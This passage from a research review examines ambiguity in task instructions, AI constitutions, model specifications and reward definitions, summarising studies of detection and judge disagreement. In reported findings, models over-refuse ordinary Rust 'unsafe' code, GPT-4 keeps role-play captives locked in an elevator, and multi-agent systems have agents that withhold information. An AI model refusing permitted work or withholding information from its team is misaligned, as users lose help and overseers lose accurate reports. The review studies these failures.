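| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 55% | 79% | 64% |
| CodeLlama-34B | August 2023 | 57% | 39% | 29% |
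| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 51% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | September 2024 | 52% | 88% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 55% | 78% | 63% |

Claude 3.5 flagged nearly everything, so its warnings carried almost no information. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better. The highest precision was 58.5%, for DeepSeek-V3 on missing details, where it flagged 88% of the ambiguous variants and 63% of the clear originals.

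Even the recall figures overstate performance, because a warning counted as correct whether or not the model identified the ambiguous words. On 164 tasks from another benchmark, BigCodeBench, Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the variants with ambiguous grammar but identified the ambiguous words in only 25%. A user who received a warning that didn't identify those words would know that something was wrong but not what to change.

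Comparing sampled programs didn't distinguish clear requirements from ambiguous ones well either. On the same BigCodeBench tasks, programs by different models behaved differently in 51% of pairs when the requirements were clear and 57% when they were ambiguous.

Ambiguity also reduced the share of generated programs that passed their tests by an average of 7.2 percentage points, but GPT-4 accounts for a large part of this. On BigCodeBench tasks, its score dropped by 27 to 32 points for every type of ambiguity, while most other models lost less than 10. Because GPT-4's drop hardly varied with the type of ambiguity, it may come from something other than ambiguity, such as the format of the prompts. Without those GPT-4 results, the average drop is about 4.4 points.

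The models in the study are all old, and the most recent, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025 and was used only in the coding tests. The results show that asking models from 2023 and 2024 directly was a poor way to detect ambiguity. Someone would have to repeat the test with newer models to find out whether this is still true.

### Asking for a list of ambiguities

Hammad and Nojiri asked models to name up to three ambiguities in a task card before any coding began. For each one, the model had to quote the phrase, explain why it mattered and suggest two readings. This is harder than giving a yes-or-no answer, which is easy to guess. Six open-weight models each did the task ten times for the same card, which describes a search for top quarks. The researchers used ChatGPT to help sort the reports, then reviewed its classifications.

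| Model | Useful | Partly useful | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 12 | 16 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 17 | 4 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 | 6 | 7 |
| All | 38 | 79 | 55 |

Only 38 of the 172 reports (22%) were useful, and the two largest models produced 30 of those. Many reports repeat the same few issues, so the useful ones may cover fewer than 38 different ambiguities. Larger models appear to do better, but this result comes from one card, and the models had unequal computing budgets.

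In a later test, Qwen3-32B examined seven cards and made 208 reports. Only 47 (23%) were about questions that the cards left open. Another 143 (69%) were about something the card had already settled, 11 were about a physics concern that went beyond the card, and 7 were based on readings the card didn't support. The model's main failing was not using the rest of the card to rule out readings.

The limit of three reports also excluded ambiguities that the model could find. When Hammad and Nojiri removed the limit, Qwen3-32B listed about eight candidates per run. For one card, the question of which jets the b-tagged rule covers appeared in nine of ten runs without the limit, but in only one of ten with it. An author who wants to catch this kind of problem may therefore do better with the longer list, but would have to read many more reports.

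### Removing information and letting the agent ask

A detector is useful only if the problem lies in the text, and one way to test this is to damage the text and observe the effect. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took long tasks that agents could already do and removed information about the goal, constraints, input or context from the instructions. In most examples this creates underspecification rather than ambiguity. For example, "Use the latest dataset" leaves out which dataset to use and where to find it.

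Gemini 3 Flash wrote the incomplete versions, and agents attempted each one several times. Pu and colleagues classified an omission as critical if the agents always failed, divergent if their results varied, and benign if they always succeeded. They discarded versions that had become a different, complete task. For instance, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a request that an agent can still carry out. Orchid's product-of-digits variant would probably have failed this check.

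The final set has 285 incomplete versions from three benchmarks. In half the runs, the agent could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the full instructions but answered only questions about the missing pieces. These are the results for 100 versions from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. Each score is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

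| Model | Full instructions | Information removed | Removed, but able to ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

(Another table in the paper gives 77% instead of 72% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the breakdown by number of removed pieces fits 72%.)

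The size of the loss is a poor guide to losses on ordinary instructions. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each solved, which is why all three start at 100%. They also chose half the incomplete versions because agents had failed every attempt at them. The recovery is more informative, because each model regained between 43% and 67% of what it had lost by asking questions. Much of the loss therefore did come from the text and could be repaired by asking.

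The results on the other two benchmarks were less consistent. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix faults in real software, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and its score did not improve, although its 79% was the highest score without asking. On a set of simulated office tasks, asking raised each model's score by only 4 to 7 points.

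Whether an agent asks about a gap in its instructions also depends on what it has been told about the user's availability. When Sonnet 4.5 read in its prompt that the user was waiting to answer questions, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When it read that the user was very busy, it asked 124 about the same tasks. Counting an agent's questions would therefore be a poor way to measure how much a specification leaves out.

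Replacing a detail with vague words could be worse than deleting it. Pu and colleagues report that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, but when the detail was missing entirely, agents sometimes asked about it. A model writing instructions could easily use such a phrase because it already has a particular file in its context.

Pu and colleagues say their work covers missing information, not sentences with several readings. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases of such sentences, with verbs such as "finalize", which could mean to save a document or to send it. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any case, even where a wrong guess might be irreversible. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that newer agents also resolve ambiguity without saying so.

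### Failures at hand-over

Studies of agents that work together show that the fault often lies outside the wording. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator describes a job to a coding sub-agent, which sees only what the orchestrator writes. The paper traces whether the names of required data fields reached the sub-agent. The orchestrator might never learn a name, might know it but leave it out of the message, or might pass it on only for the sub-agent to make a mistake. In all 25 failures involving response fields, the orchestrator had never obtained the names. A detector that read its message would have found nothing ambiguous, and only someone who knew the missing names could have noticed the gap.

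Other hand-over failures do change the text. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that a firm restriction could weaken or disappear when one agent reworded it for the next, but not when the next agent received it directly. The new wording might be clear but wrong, so an ambiguity detector would have to compare it with the original to catch the error.

Misreading is one of many causes of failure in multi-agent systems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists misinterpreted questions alongside unsupported claims, missed exceptions and tool results that agents ignored or failed to share. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an estimate that about a third of failures in these systems are miscoordination, but that category also includes agents that withhold information or stray from the task.

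*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a fixed format for messages between agents, so that a program can check that every field is present. This check would not catch ambiguous wording within a field, such as "finalize", which two agents could understand differently.

### When the writer checks its own text

Suppose a planning agent decides that a product should display the current weather all day, and writes "The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours." If the same agent checks the sentence, it will probably read it the same way, because its plan is still in its context. A fresh copy of the model doesn't have the plan, but it may have the same default reading because it has the same training. Twenty copies could all agree on the day-long display, while a model from another developer builds a 24-hour forecast. This is the same shared-reader problem that affected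 the engineers who all made the same assumption about the water tank.

The agreement may be enough if the same model will carry out the instruction. The ambiguity does harm when the text has a different reader, such as a person who approves the plan, a sub-agent built on another model, or a later version of the same model.

None of these studies tests this directly by having a model write an instruction, reread it and compare its reading with an outsider's. Hammad and Nojiri come closest, although people wrote their task cards. The instruction on one card is to plot the top quark's mass between 100 and 250 GeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass. The card has no instruction to discard collisions outside that range. Qwen3-14B still wrote programs that discarded them in nine runs out of ten, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so in all ten. The entropy across runs is 0.47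 bits for the smaller model and zero for the larger one, so the agreement between the larger model's runs would hide the problem completely.

Qwen3-14B then reviewed its own programs against the card and missed the unrequested cut in all nine. This fits the shared-reader explanation, but ordinary reviewing errors could also be responsible. The model first summarised each program, and its summaries omitted the cut. The review also missed seven of eight programs that measured the distance to the wrong jet, even though the card named the right one. On other cards it did better, catching nine of ten wrong limits for muons (a type of particle) and all ten programs that measured the wrong angle.

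The researchers rewrote the card so that the mass range became an instruction to discard collisions. The 32-billion-parameter model then made no mistakes on this point in ten runs. But this doesn't show that clearer wording corrected its reading, because the model had already been treating the range as an instruction to discard collisions.

Orchid provides a weaker hint. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the ambiguous variants and the reference explanations, and was also one of the models tested. On BigCodeBench tasks, it suggested plausible readings more often than any other model for all four types of ambiguity, as one would expect if it recognised ambiguities it had written. But on HumanEval+ tasks, Claude 3.5 did so more often.

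A direct test would be simple to run. The writing model would first record the intended result for a few specific inputs, for example what the weather product should display after three hours. A fresh copy of the model, a model from another developer and a person would then each predict the results from the instruction alone. If only the fresh copy's predictions matched the recorded results, the instruction would depend on a reading that only copies of the writing model share.

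## Written rules for AI models: measuring disagreement among readers

Developers also write specifications for how their models should behave. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT. During training, another model often decides whether a reply complies with these documents.

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, has two stages. In the first, a model writes replies, criticises each one against a randomly chosen principle and revises it. A new model then learns from the revised replies. In the second, the new model writes pairs of replies, and a judge model picks the one in each pair that better follows a principle. Reinforcement learning then uses these choices to make the new model more likely to behave in ways that score well.

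An ambiguous principle affects every choice the judge makes with it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "minimize harm", which could refer only to physical injury or also to hurt feelings and damaged reputations. Suppose a user asks for an honest opinion of a novel, and the judge has to choose between a blunt reply and a gentle one. If the judge switches between the two readings, its choices contradict each other, so the training signal is noisy and the model learns little from the principle. If the judge always counts hurt feelings as harm, its choices are consistent and the model learns to soften its criticism, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

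In the same paper, GPT-4 played a robot that runs an elevator during a deadly epidemic and applied Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm. GPT-4 kept a couple locked in the elevator, reasoning that imprisonment might count as harm but the virus was worse. The main text reports that it eventually let them out, but the printed dialogue ends after 16 hours with the doors still shut.

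### Five models and 56 rules

He et al. measure a rule's ambiguity by the entropy of a panel's answers. The panel is made up of "reasonable interpreters", meaning ones that rely on the rule's text, have a legal or practical justification for their approach, and reason without contradicting themselves. The first panel was five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model read a rule, a user's message and a reply, then judged whether the reply complied with the rule, answering yes or no.

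The researchers adapted the 56 rules from a 2023 version of Claude's constitution. The messages and replies came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The panel judged every rule on 1,000 conversations, and the five rules with the highest entropy on 5,000.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. The models disagreed most on Rule 3, which requires a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", with disagreement in 94% of conversations and an average entropy of 0.81 bits. On Rule 47, which requires a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in 86% of conversations.

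The count of 20 rules makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because a single dissenter is enough to split the panel. If each model independently gave an unusual answer 13% of the time, the panel would split in half the conversations. But occasional unusual answers can't explain Rule 3, where the panel split in 94% of conversations. Five models answering by coin toss would split just as often, with an average entropy of 0.83 bits.

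The likely cause is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and gets one, a strict judge would answer no because the reply doesn't recognise a right to equality. A lenient judge would decide that the rule has no bearing on pasta and answer yes. The models had no way to answer that the rule didn't apply.

The researchers (He and colleagues) may have introduced this problem when they rewrote each of Anthropic's principles as an absolute requirement beginning "Your response must". The original principles told a judge to choose the better of two replies, for example the one that "most supports and encourages freedom". Two pasta recipes would tie under that principle, but under the new wording a judge has to decide whether a recipe that doesn't mention freedom breaks the rule. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about Claude's actual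 training than the source of the rules suggests.

The instructions also required the models to answer without explanation, so nobody could check whether a dissenting answer came from a reasonable interpretation or a mistake.

### Twelve legal strategies

The second panel was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each reply under 12 instructions for interpreting a rule. The "Narrow" instruction is to apply the ordinary meaning of the words, and the "Broad" instruction is to serve the purpose behind them. The other ten come from legal canons in *Reading Law*, a handbook by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under "Surplus Meaning", for example, the model is to assume that every word adds something, as Sotomayor did when she argued that the wider reading in *Lockhart* made the list redundant.

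The two panels rank the rules' ambiguity differently. Rule 3 had the highest entropy among the five models but one of the lowest, at most 0.03, when Qwen2.5-32B used 12 different strategies. Rules 2 and 5, on torture and on freedom of thought, split the five models in only 24% and 21% of conversations but had the third and fourth highest entropy across the 12 strategies. He and colleagues list 19 of the highest-entropy rules for the first panel and 20 for the second. Eight rules appear on both lists, compared with about seven expected by chance.

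This suggests that the panels measure different things. Qwen2.5-32B seems to answer consistently when asked whether a pasta recipe can break Rule 3, and the strategies hardly change its answer. Other models seem to answer differently. The first panel therefore measures differences in how models tend to answer, while the second measures how much one model's answers depend on its instructions. A rule's entropy is hard to interpret without knowing which panel produced it.

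The researchers then gave all five models the same strategy to see whether they would agree more often. The results for the five rules with the highest entropy were:

| Rule | No strategy | Best strategy | Worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) | 0.79 (Narrow) |
| 21: minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (Broad or Harmonization) | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
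| 46: show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (Harmonization) | 0.57 (Consistent Usage) |
| 47: desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning) | 0.71 (several) |
| 54: be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) | 0.67 (Omitted Case) |

Most strategies helped, but none was best for every rule. Negative Implication, which treats anything a rule doesn't list as deliberately left out, was the best strategy for Rule 3 and the worst for Rule 21. Even with the best strategy, a good deal of disagreement remained.

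Restricting the permitted strategies can raise the entropy, although He et al. argue that it can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If nine of ten strategies lead to "yes" and one leads to "no", the entropy is 0.47 bits. If a developer then permits only two strategies, one leading to each answer, it rises to 1 bit. The researchers acknowledge that some strategies failed to reduce disagreement in practice.

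A strategy can also change which answer the models agree on. Without instructions, all five models tended to give the same verdict as Broad in cases where Narrow and Broad led to opposite verdicts. A developer who doesn't specify a strategy in effect chooses the judge model's default, which may differ between models. Choosing the strategy with the lowest entropy would be a poor solution, because a rule's meaning would then depend on how easily models agree on it.

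### Rewriting rules to reduce disagreement

One can also change the rule instead of how judges read it. He and colleagues tried two methods of having a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite the five rules that had the highest entropy under the 12 strategies.

1. **Prompting.** The small model sees a rule and three conversations that divided the judge's strategies. It writes ten revisions, the program keeps the one with the lowest entropy, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds.
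2. **Reinforcement learning.** The small model writes revisions and learns from a score for each one. The score is 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance), where edit distance measures how many characters have changed.

The paper's preferred revisions all match those of one model, which was trained with reinforcement learning on all five rules. For example, Rule 42 changed from "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" to "Your response must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity." This lowered its entropy from 0.413 to 0.033 on the 5,000 test conversations. With 12 strategies, entropy would be 0.413 if one strategy gave a different result from the other 11 in every conversation, and 0.033 if this happened once in every twelve or thirteen conversations.

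| Rule | Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after | Annotators' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 | 0.43 |
| 4 | Respect privacy, reputation and property | Don't infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 | 0.71 |
| 5 | Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 | 0.67 |
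| 42 | Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| 53 | Minimise long-term risks | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a check on whether the revisions kept the rules' original meaning. Seven people gave a revision 1 if it mostly preserved the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. Most approved all five revisions in the table. The averages suggest that only six people rated Rule 5 and five rated Rule 42. At least one person must have given Rule 2 a −1.

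The revision changed the rule, but the paper contradicts itself about how. In its discussion section, the paper treats "discourage and oppose" as the new wording and warns that it requires a model to denounce torture whatever the context. The figure that lists the rules and the appendix both give this as the original wording, so the discussion section probably has the two versions reversed. If so, the revision weakened the rule. A neutral description of a medieval torture device would arguably break the original rule but comply with the new one.

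The prompting method changed meanings much more. It rewrote Rule 53, on long-term risks for humanity, to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but six of the seven annotators apparently said the meaning had changed, and the other was unsure. He et al. think the small model was fitting the rule too closely to its example conversations, and they recommend that a person review every revision.

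Reinforcement learning avoided such drastic changes partly because of the edit distance, but that distance counts changed characters, which is a crude measure of changes in meaning. Adding "not" to a rule changes only a few characters but reverses its meaning. The score also doesn't measure what the rule's author wanted, and the researchers say that consistent judgments may still differ from the author's intent.

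Entropy could also be low because ordinary conversations satisfy the rule trivially. Three of the five revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. A pasta recipe doesn't clearly "discourage and oppose" torture, so different strategies can lead to different answers under the original duty. Under a prohibition, all 12 strategies should agree, because the recipe plainly doesn't promote or condone torture. Agreement about recipes doesn't show that judges would agree about a violent film script or a question about prison conditions, which are the kinds of conversations the rule is meant for.

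Rules 42 and 53 could have the opposite problem. A pasta recipe contains no actions that reduce global risks, so every strategy might produce the answer "no". Entropy is the same whether 98% of answers are yes or 98% are no. A model trained with a judge that marks nearly every ordinary reply as a failure might learn to add warnings about the future of humanity to its recipes.

He and colleagues don't report how often the answers were yes, so we can't tell from their results whether this explanation is right. They do observe that stable rules tend to be narrow prohibitions, such as the rule against threats and aggression, which fits the explanation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that raw agreement can greatly overstate consistency when one answer dominates. Two judges who ignore the rule and each answer "yes" at random 98% of the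 time will agree about 96% of the time.

Qwen2.5-32B judged the revisions in both training and the final test, so the small model may have learned wording that suits that judge. The five-model panel never judged the new rules. A better test would use that panel, include only conversations in which the rule matters, and report the share of yes answers alongside the entropy.

### Requests that set values against each other

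Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used difficult requests instead of ordinary conversations. They worked in five steps:

1. **Pair values.** They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real use, such as "diplomatic cooperation".
2. **Write requests.** Three models wrote requests that force a trade-off between the two values, including versions in which the user leans heavily to one side. This produced over 410,000 requests, of which about 300,000 were sufficiently different from one another.
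3. **Collect replies.** Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered.
4. **Score replies.** For each value, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favour). A model then matched each reply to a point on the scale.
5. **Measure disagreement.** The score for a request is the standard deviation of the 12 positions, taken for whichever value gives the larger figure.

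One request asked whether an internet company should charge low-income rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairer prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. If six models scored 5 on a value and six scored 2, the standard deviation would be 1.5, the researchers' threshold for high disagreement. It would be only 0.83 if one model scored 6 and the rest scored 3. Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

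Different companies have different specifications, so a disagreement between Claude and GPT-4.1 doesn't show a fault in either company's text. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked more closely at five OpenAI models, which are meant to follow the same Model Spec. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole specification and labelled each reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A reply failed if at least two judges labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous.

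| Verdict on the five replies | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models failed on 9.7% of the requests with high disagreement among them and 0.7% of those with low disagreement. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the specification. If five models try very different answers and none complies, a compliant answer may not exist.

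That is plausible for some requests, but the table gives a simpler explanation for much of the increase. Models may simply make more mistakes on some requests than on others. Failures of every kind are more common when the models disagree. Among requests where at least one model failed, the share where all five failed was 4.6% in the random set, 5.9% in the set that divided all 12 models and 6.2% in the set that divided the OpenAI models. These shares are close, given that each set had only 1,000 requests.

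The figure also depends on how the judges' verdicts are combined. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a reply, all five models fail on 49.4% of the high-disagreement requests instead of 9.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 objected to 48.1% of 5,000 replies, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs of judges agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, which Zhang and colleagues call moderate agreement.

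Newer models may violate their written rules less often. The ICML 2026 paper *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An AI auditor then pressures models over several turns of conversation. The violation rate on Anthropic's constitution was 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's specification, it was 11.7% for GPT-4o and 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The improvement could come from training on the specifications, better training in general, or models recognising that they are being tested, and the audit can't separate these explanations.

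A low violation rate does not show that a specification is clear, either. To turn a passage into a testable statement, the auditor has to choose one reading of it. If the model's behavior fits that reading, the model passes even if the passage can be read another way. *SpecEval* (2025), an earlier system that checks models against individual statements in their developers' specifications, has the same limit, because a judge model decides what counts as compliance.

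### What the panels detect

The judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues had to explain their verdicts, so it is possible to see what some of the disagreements were about. They include every fault that the backup-server example illustrated, as well as a plain mistake by the models:

| Request | What happened | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| A parent wants a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. | o3 passed a curriculum because it contained nothing false. Claude Sonnet 4 failed it for leaving out established science. | Ambiguity: being factual may mean avoiding falsehoods, or also avoiding misleading omissions. |
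| A company asks about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. | Two models took opposite sides, and both broke the rule requiring an objective point of view. | Vagueness: the boundary of "objective" is unclear. |
| A user in danger asks how to build a weapon for self-defence. | All five OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer options. All passed. | Underspecification: the rules don't settle how much help should come with a refusal. |
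| A user wants a relative's account of the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis. | A model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the refusal because a model may push back. Claude Sonnet 4 failed it because users may have their own text transformed. | Conflict between two rules. |
| A programmer asks for "unsafe" code, an ordinary feature of the language Rust. | Larger models refused and smaller ones helped. | A model error, with no obvious fault in the text. |

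A disagreement score would not distinguish between these cases. Defining "factual" would settle the first, but the Holocaust case requires deciding which of two rules takes priority, and rewording would not help a model that mistakes normal programming for a cyberattack.

The panel can also miss a fault when the models agree. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to the judges, this broke a rule that a model should be able to present any point on a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues think this rule conflicts with the rules on factual accuracy, a problem that disagreement between replies would not have revealed.

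In a summary of their study, Zhang and colleagues accept that models may differ partly because of their training data and methods, not only because of gaps in a specification. The results could also be biased because the list of values came from Claude's conversations and Claude models did most of the scoring.

There is some evidence that models disagree over the same texts as people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with human coders in 14 studies. In the seven studies where the human coders were more consistent, the models agreed with a human coder on about 89% of the texts that were clear to people and 66% of the texts that people disagreed on. A panel of models can therefore identify difficult texts, but some of the difficulty may come from the text being judged rather than the rule.

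More capable models probably make better panels. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro label WildChat conversations under a detailed set of rules. They disagreed 191 times. In a sample that people checked, most disagreements reflected real difficulties, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. But when the small GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus 4.6, it was too strict 93% of the time, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exceptions that followed. The older, mid-sized models that judged the 56 rules may have made similar mistakes, which would have raised the entropy even where the wording was clear.

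In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) deal with the pasta problem by asking each rater separately whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. In their example, students can't use AI for homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself. The rule doesn't prohibit this, but it doesn't clearly permit it either.

A rater scores 1 for "permits, doesn't prohibit", 0 for the reverse, and 0.5 if both answers are yes or both are no. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the disagreement on a case is

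d = 4x̄(1 − x̄).

The value of d ranges from 0 to 1 and splits exactly into two parts: how undecided individual raters are, and how much they differ from one another. Suppose ten raters apply Rule 3 to the pasta recipe. If all ten say that the rule neither permits nor prohibits the recipe, then x̄ is 0.5 and d is 1, all of it from individual indecision. If five are sure that the recipe complies and five are sure that it doesn't, d is also 1, but all of it comes from differences between raters. In the first case the author should say when the rule applies, and in the second the author has to choose between two readings.

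Dong and colleagues had language models play the raters and found a substantial correlation with human disagreement, though in only one field, university rules on speech. The method also identified policies that sounded decisive but divided raters, whereas asking a model to rate ambiguity directly did not. Models similarly did poorly on Orchid when researchers asked them whether a requirement was ambiguous.

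Neither question shows whether raters disagree because of a fault in the text or because a rater was careless. To find out, a developer could follow Hou and colleagues by adding a clarification, such as "This rule applies only to replies that discuss how people should be treated," and checking whether the panel still disagrees.

### Rules left open on purpose

Some disagreement may be unavoidable, though all these measures treat it as something to reduce. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), by Buyl and colleagues, examines the discretion that people and models have when they decide which of two replies better follows a set of principles. It treats some of this discretion as necessary, because no set of principles settles every case. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper found that both human and model annotators keep significant discretion even with a detailed specification.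 In the summary by He and colleagues, the danger is that annotators may use this discretion arbitrarily and that models may fail to learn how people use it.

Discretion can also be useful. Lawmakers often choose a broad standard because they can't foresee every situation, and He and colleagues accept that the same reasoning may apply to AI. Their Rule 22 forbids specific medical advice and was very stable under the 12 strategies. But if a user writes that someone is choking, a model that follows the rule strictly might withhold instructions that could save a life. A vaguer rule, such as "act as a careful and caring person would", might produce a better reply even though readers would disagree more about what it requires.

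Anthropic's newer constitution relies heavily on judgment. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares it to a letter that tries to pass on wisdom and advice. A panel would probably disagree often about whether a reply followed such a letter, and its writers might not mind.

Critics object that nobody outside the model can tell in advance what it will do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic's approach at the time for letting the model decide how to balance conflicting principles, which left its intended behaviour unspecified. According to He and colleagues, open-ended laws work because courts publish their reasons, follow precedent and can be overruled on appeal. Training a model on a judge's verdicts lacks these safeguards.

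*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related problem. A judge model that must return a verdict picks one interpretation even when the rules leave the case open. The verdict then looks as though it followed from the rules, so the developer never learns that other interpretations were possible. Letting the judge answer "unclear", as Zhang and colleagues did, keeps some of that information, although they then counted "unclear" as a failure.

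Dong and colleagues found no evidence in two large public discussions that more ambiguous statements won broader support, although mediators use ambiguous wording to get both sides to sign agreements. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. If that holds for AI constitutions, flexibility in unforeseen cases is a better reason to leave a rule open to interpretation than compromise among the people writing it.

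Authors could record which rules they have left open and why, and give examples of replies they would and wouldn't accept. In the choking case, they might accept first-aid instructions or an urgent message to call an ambulance, but not a refusal to discuss medicine. If a panel then split between the first two replies, its members would be using the discretion the authors intended. A split over the refusal would reveal a fault in the rules.

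## Reward definitions: one sentence, several reward functions

Turning a written description into a reward function means choosing one interpretation of it, and that choice can change what a robot or AI model learns to do.

Suppose a hotel defines its cleaning robot's reward as "one point for every room cleaned within ten minutes". On reading A, the robot earns a point for each room that takes less than ten minutes to clean. On reading B, it earns a point for each room it finishes in the first ten minutes of the shift. A hotel with a long day's cleaning ahead probably means A, and one with guests waiting for rooms probably means B.

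A policy is a learning system's way of choosing what to do in each situation. Suppose the robot's battery allows only two policies. Policy P works at full power, cleans three rooms in ten minutes and then runs out of battery. Policy Q works at low power and cleans one room every eight minutes for eighty minutes.

| Policy | Rooms cleaned | Points under A | Points under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: fast, then stops | 3 | 3 | 3 |
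| Q: slow and steady | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Training on A leads to Q, and training on B leads to P. If the hotel meant A but the reward follows B, the robot earns 3 points instead of 10, a loss of 7 points (70%). If the hotel meant B but the reward follows A, the robot earns 1 point instead of 3, a loss of 2 points (67%). Researchers call this loss regret.

Comparing parse trees does not reveal this ambiguity, because "within ten minutes" modifies "cleaned" on both readings and the tree is the same. The readings differ only in when the ten minutes start.

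The harm from the ambiguity also depends on the robot. If its battery lasted the whole shift, it could clean 24 rooms at full power, which would earn the highest possible score under both readings. A hotel that meant B would then lose nothing if the reward followed A. But a robot trained on B would earn no more reward by working past the first ten minutes, so a hotel that meant A could still get 3 clean rooms instead of 24.

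### Three routes from a description to a reward

One route is to have a language model write the reward function as code. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, a position paper, argue that this will make hand-written rewards obsolete. Their main example is EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 reads a simulator's source code and a task description, writes a reward function, and revises it after seeing the results of training. On 29 robotics tasks, its rewards outperformed those of human experts 83% of the time. For the hotel robot, the choice of reading would come down to one variable:

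- Reading A: `room.finished - room.started < 10`
- Reading B: `room.finished - shift.started < 10`

Either line would run without an error, and a reviewer who had the same reading in mind would approve it.

A reward function can also be derived from preferences. A language model reads the description and picks whichever of two possible runs fits it better. A program then finds a reward function that agrees with these choices. Each comparison requires the model to choose a reading of the description. If it picks Q over P, it uses reading A for that comparison, whether or not its output mentions the alternative.

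The remaining route is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model applies to each response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, cₖ a criterion, wₖ its weight and s the judge's score for that criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that checking an answer against a known solution is the special case with a single criterion. The judge chooses an interpretation of the rubric each time it scores a response.

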